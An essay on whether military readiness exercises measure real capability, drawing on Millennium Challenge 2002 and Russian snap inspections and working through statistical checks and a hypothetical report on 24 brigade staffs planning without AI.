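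This is one side's account, and some of the changes had practical causes. Live troops had to land on schedule, and the controllers lacked the people to run a full battle around the clock. Red's commander also records that the naval officer took a cruiser off the list of Blue's losses because the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft.

Bringing the ships back was reasonable if the aim was to give thousands of people two more weeks of practice. But from then on Blue could not fail as a real force could, so its later successes were poor evidence that the new way of fighting worked. Red's commander made this point repeatedly. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nevertheless called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

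Controllers testing a brigade without AI will face the same temptation, because if the staff has no sound option by hour 12, its battalions have nothing to rehearse. The controllers can record the failure and then hand over a ready-made plan.

### Surprise inspections in Russia

Even a surprise test that works well can measure the wrong thing. Russia brought back snap exercises to assess its units' readiness as part of the changes to its training after 2009, according to CNA's *Training in the Russian Armed Forces* (2023). The Moscow Times' *Armed Forces Conducting Combat Readiness Drills* (2014) reported that Russia held at least six in 2013. Wilk's *Russian army justifies its reforms* (2013) described them as larger than any other exercises in Russia's recent history.

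At least one of these tests found real faults. Brigade repair battalions could handle only about 5 per cent of equipment repairs and sent most of the rest to depots, according to CACI Analyst (2013). A deputy defence minister promised that the battalions would be able to do basic repairs by June.

Nine years later the Russian army performed poorly in its invasion of Ukraine. Connable (2022), in *Russia's 'Demonstration Army' Is a Red Flag for U.S. Security Force Assistance*, argues that Russia had put dramatic public displays ahead of exercises that simulate combat. But the inspections may not have been just for show, since a snap inspection could have measured accurately how fast a unit got moving without testing whether its headquarters could plan an invasion. RUSI's *Understanding Russia's Great Games* points out that only one recent exercise, Zapad 2021, matched the invasion in scale,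 and it practised defence on friendly soil.

The failure had many other causes. *Armies and Autocrats* (2023) lists five factors, among them Vladimir Putin's control of the armed forces, which drove out critics, and the army's inability to attract talented young people. Russia's civilian leaders rarely had the skills to judge what the military was doing, according to ECFR's *Brass tacks* (2024). Even honest inspections might have found the faults without anyone fixing them. The Russian case is therefore weak evidence that inspections become rituals, but it is a good reason to ask what a surprise test covers. A brigade staff that can assemble at 3 a.m. with paper maps and a working radio has shown that it is ready to start planning, but its ability to plan is still untested.

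### What a predictable exercise is good for

A test can be nearly useless as evidence of readiness and still be worth holding. Officers who plan a familiar river defence by hand practise reading an order, working out march times and arguing over a map. They also find out which maps and contacts they lack, whether or not they knew the date in advance. The Missouri airmen learned from an exercise their own unit had planned that they needed a paper process. Clarke criticises fantasy documents, but he also describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

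A yearly exercise also requires someone to keep the paper maps and remember how last year's test went. An army that dropped the exercise because it had become too easy might later have to rebuild it from nothing, which would be harder than improving a weak exercise that was still running.

No one appears to have measured how much staffs learn from predictable exercises, so an army can't say how many it should hold. It could reasonably hold them often, call them training, and keep their results out of any report on readiness. The harm begins when a senior commander treats a pass in one of these exercises as evidence of readiness and, for example, cuts the number of planners.

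### Telling a live test from a ritual

If a test still measures readiness, its results should change when the staff's ability to plan changes, and examiners can check whether they do. They could secretly include a plan with deliberate faults among the real ones, such as a reserve that reaches a bridge ten minutes after the enemy, and see whether the judges pass it. They could also give the test to officers who have never planned together. If those officers do as well as an experienced staff, the test is probably too easy.

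Someone who has only the records can start by looking for failures. If each staff had a 90 per cent chance of passing, 20 staffs would all pass about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), and 40 would all pass only about 1.5 per cent of the time. An unbroken run of 40 passes means either the staffs are very good or the standard is low. The army can find out which by making the test harder until some staffs fail. A few recorded failures don't show that the test measures planning, since the examiners might fail staffs for missing signatures and never for bad plans.

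Results from announced and unannounced tests should also be close. Suppose 19 of 20 staffs pass with six weeks' notice and 11 of 20 pass without any. The gap is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 64, so it is unlikely to be chance. It could come from borrowed planners and stored plans, or the staffs may have used the six weeks to practise and improved. Even if they did improve, the announced result describes staffs that have had six weeks to prepare, so an army that expects less warning of a war should use the unannounced result. The comparison is useful only if the standard is hard enough to fail, because a test that is too easy could produce pass rates of 100 per cent with or without notice.

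When a staff fails the test, some change should follow that an outsider can see. The next year's duty roster and training calendar are better places to look for it than the lessons-learned paper, because they show whether the staff got the engineer it lacked or spent a week planning by hand. Birkland's argument is a reason not to rely on the lessons-learned paper for this.

Finally, examiners should not keep using the same scenario. If they have to reuse one to compare staffs, they can check for leaks by listing the results by test date. Staffs tested in November should do no better than those tested in March, unless they have had more practice in between.

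### Twenty-four passes out of 24

Suppose the general responsible for an army's training receives this report. Over the past year, examiners tested 24 brigade staffs without AI, and all 24 met the standard, which was to produce two sound options within 12 hours. Twenty-two of them had six weeks' notice. Of the two that had no notice, one passed and the other failed, then passed a week later on the same scenario. Every staff planned the same river defence. The first six took 11 hours on average and the last six took 7. Nine of the staffs that had notice also had planners on loan from their divisions. The report recommends that current training continue.

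The general should first correct the total. One staff failed at its first attempt, so 23 of the 24 passed. Nine of those 23 may have passed only because they borrowed planners. The other 15 of the 24 used only their own officers. Thirteen of them were given notice, and all 13 passed. The other two were tested without notice, and one passed and one failed, which is almost no evidence.

The fall from 11 hours to 7 may mean that the later staffs had heard about the river, or that they had more months to practise. The general could have someone read the plans in the order the staffs were tested. If the first six put the reserve in several places and the last six all put it behind the same hill, the later staffs had probably seen an answer. The staff that failed may have passed its retest because it remembered the problem, as the report mentions no change to its people or training.

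The brigades may still be able to plan. Most of them produced two sound options by hand, and some probably learned a good deal from it. But the general doesn't know whether they could do it next Monday, at a different river, with whichever officers are on duty.

He could learn more by having examiners pick six of the 22 staffs that had notice at random and test them the same morning on a new problem, with no borrowed planners. At 40 officers a staff, this would take 240 planner-days. If five or six pass, he has better reason to believe the original report. If only two pass, chance is unlikely to be the reason, and he still has to find out why the staffs passed before. He could then test some of the remaining staffs with notice but on a new river, and others on the old river but without notice, and see which still pass.
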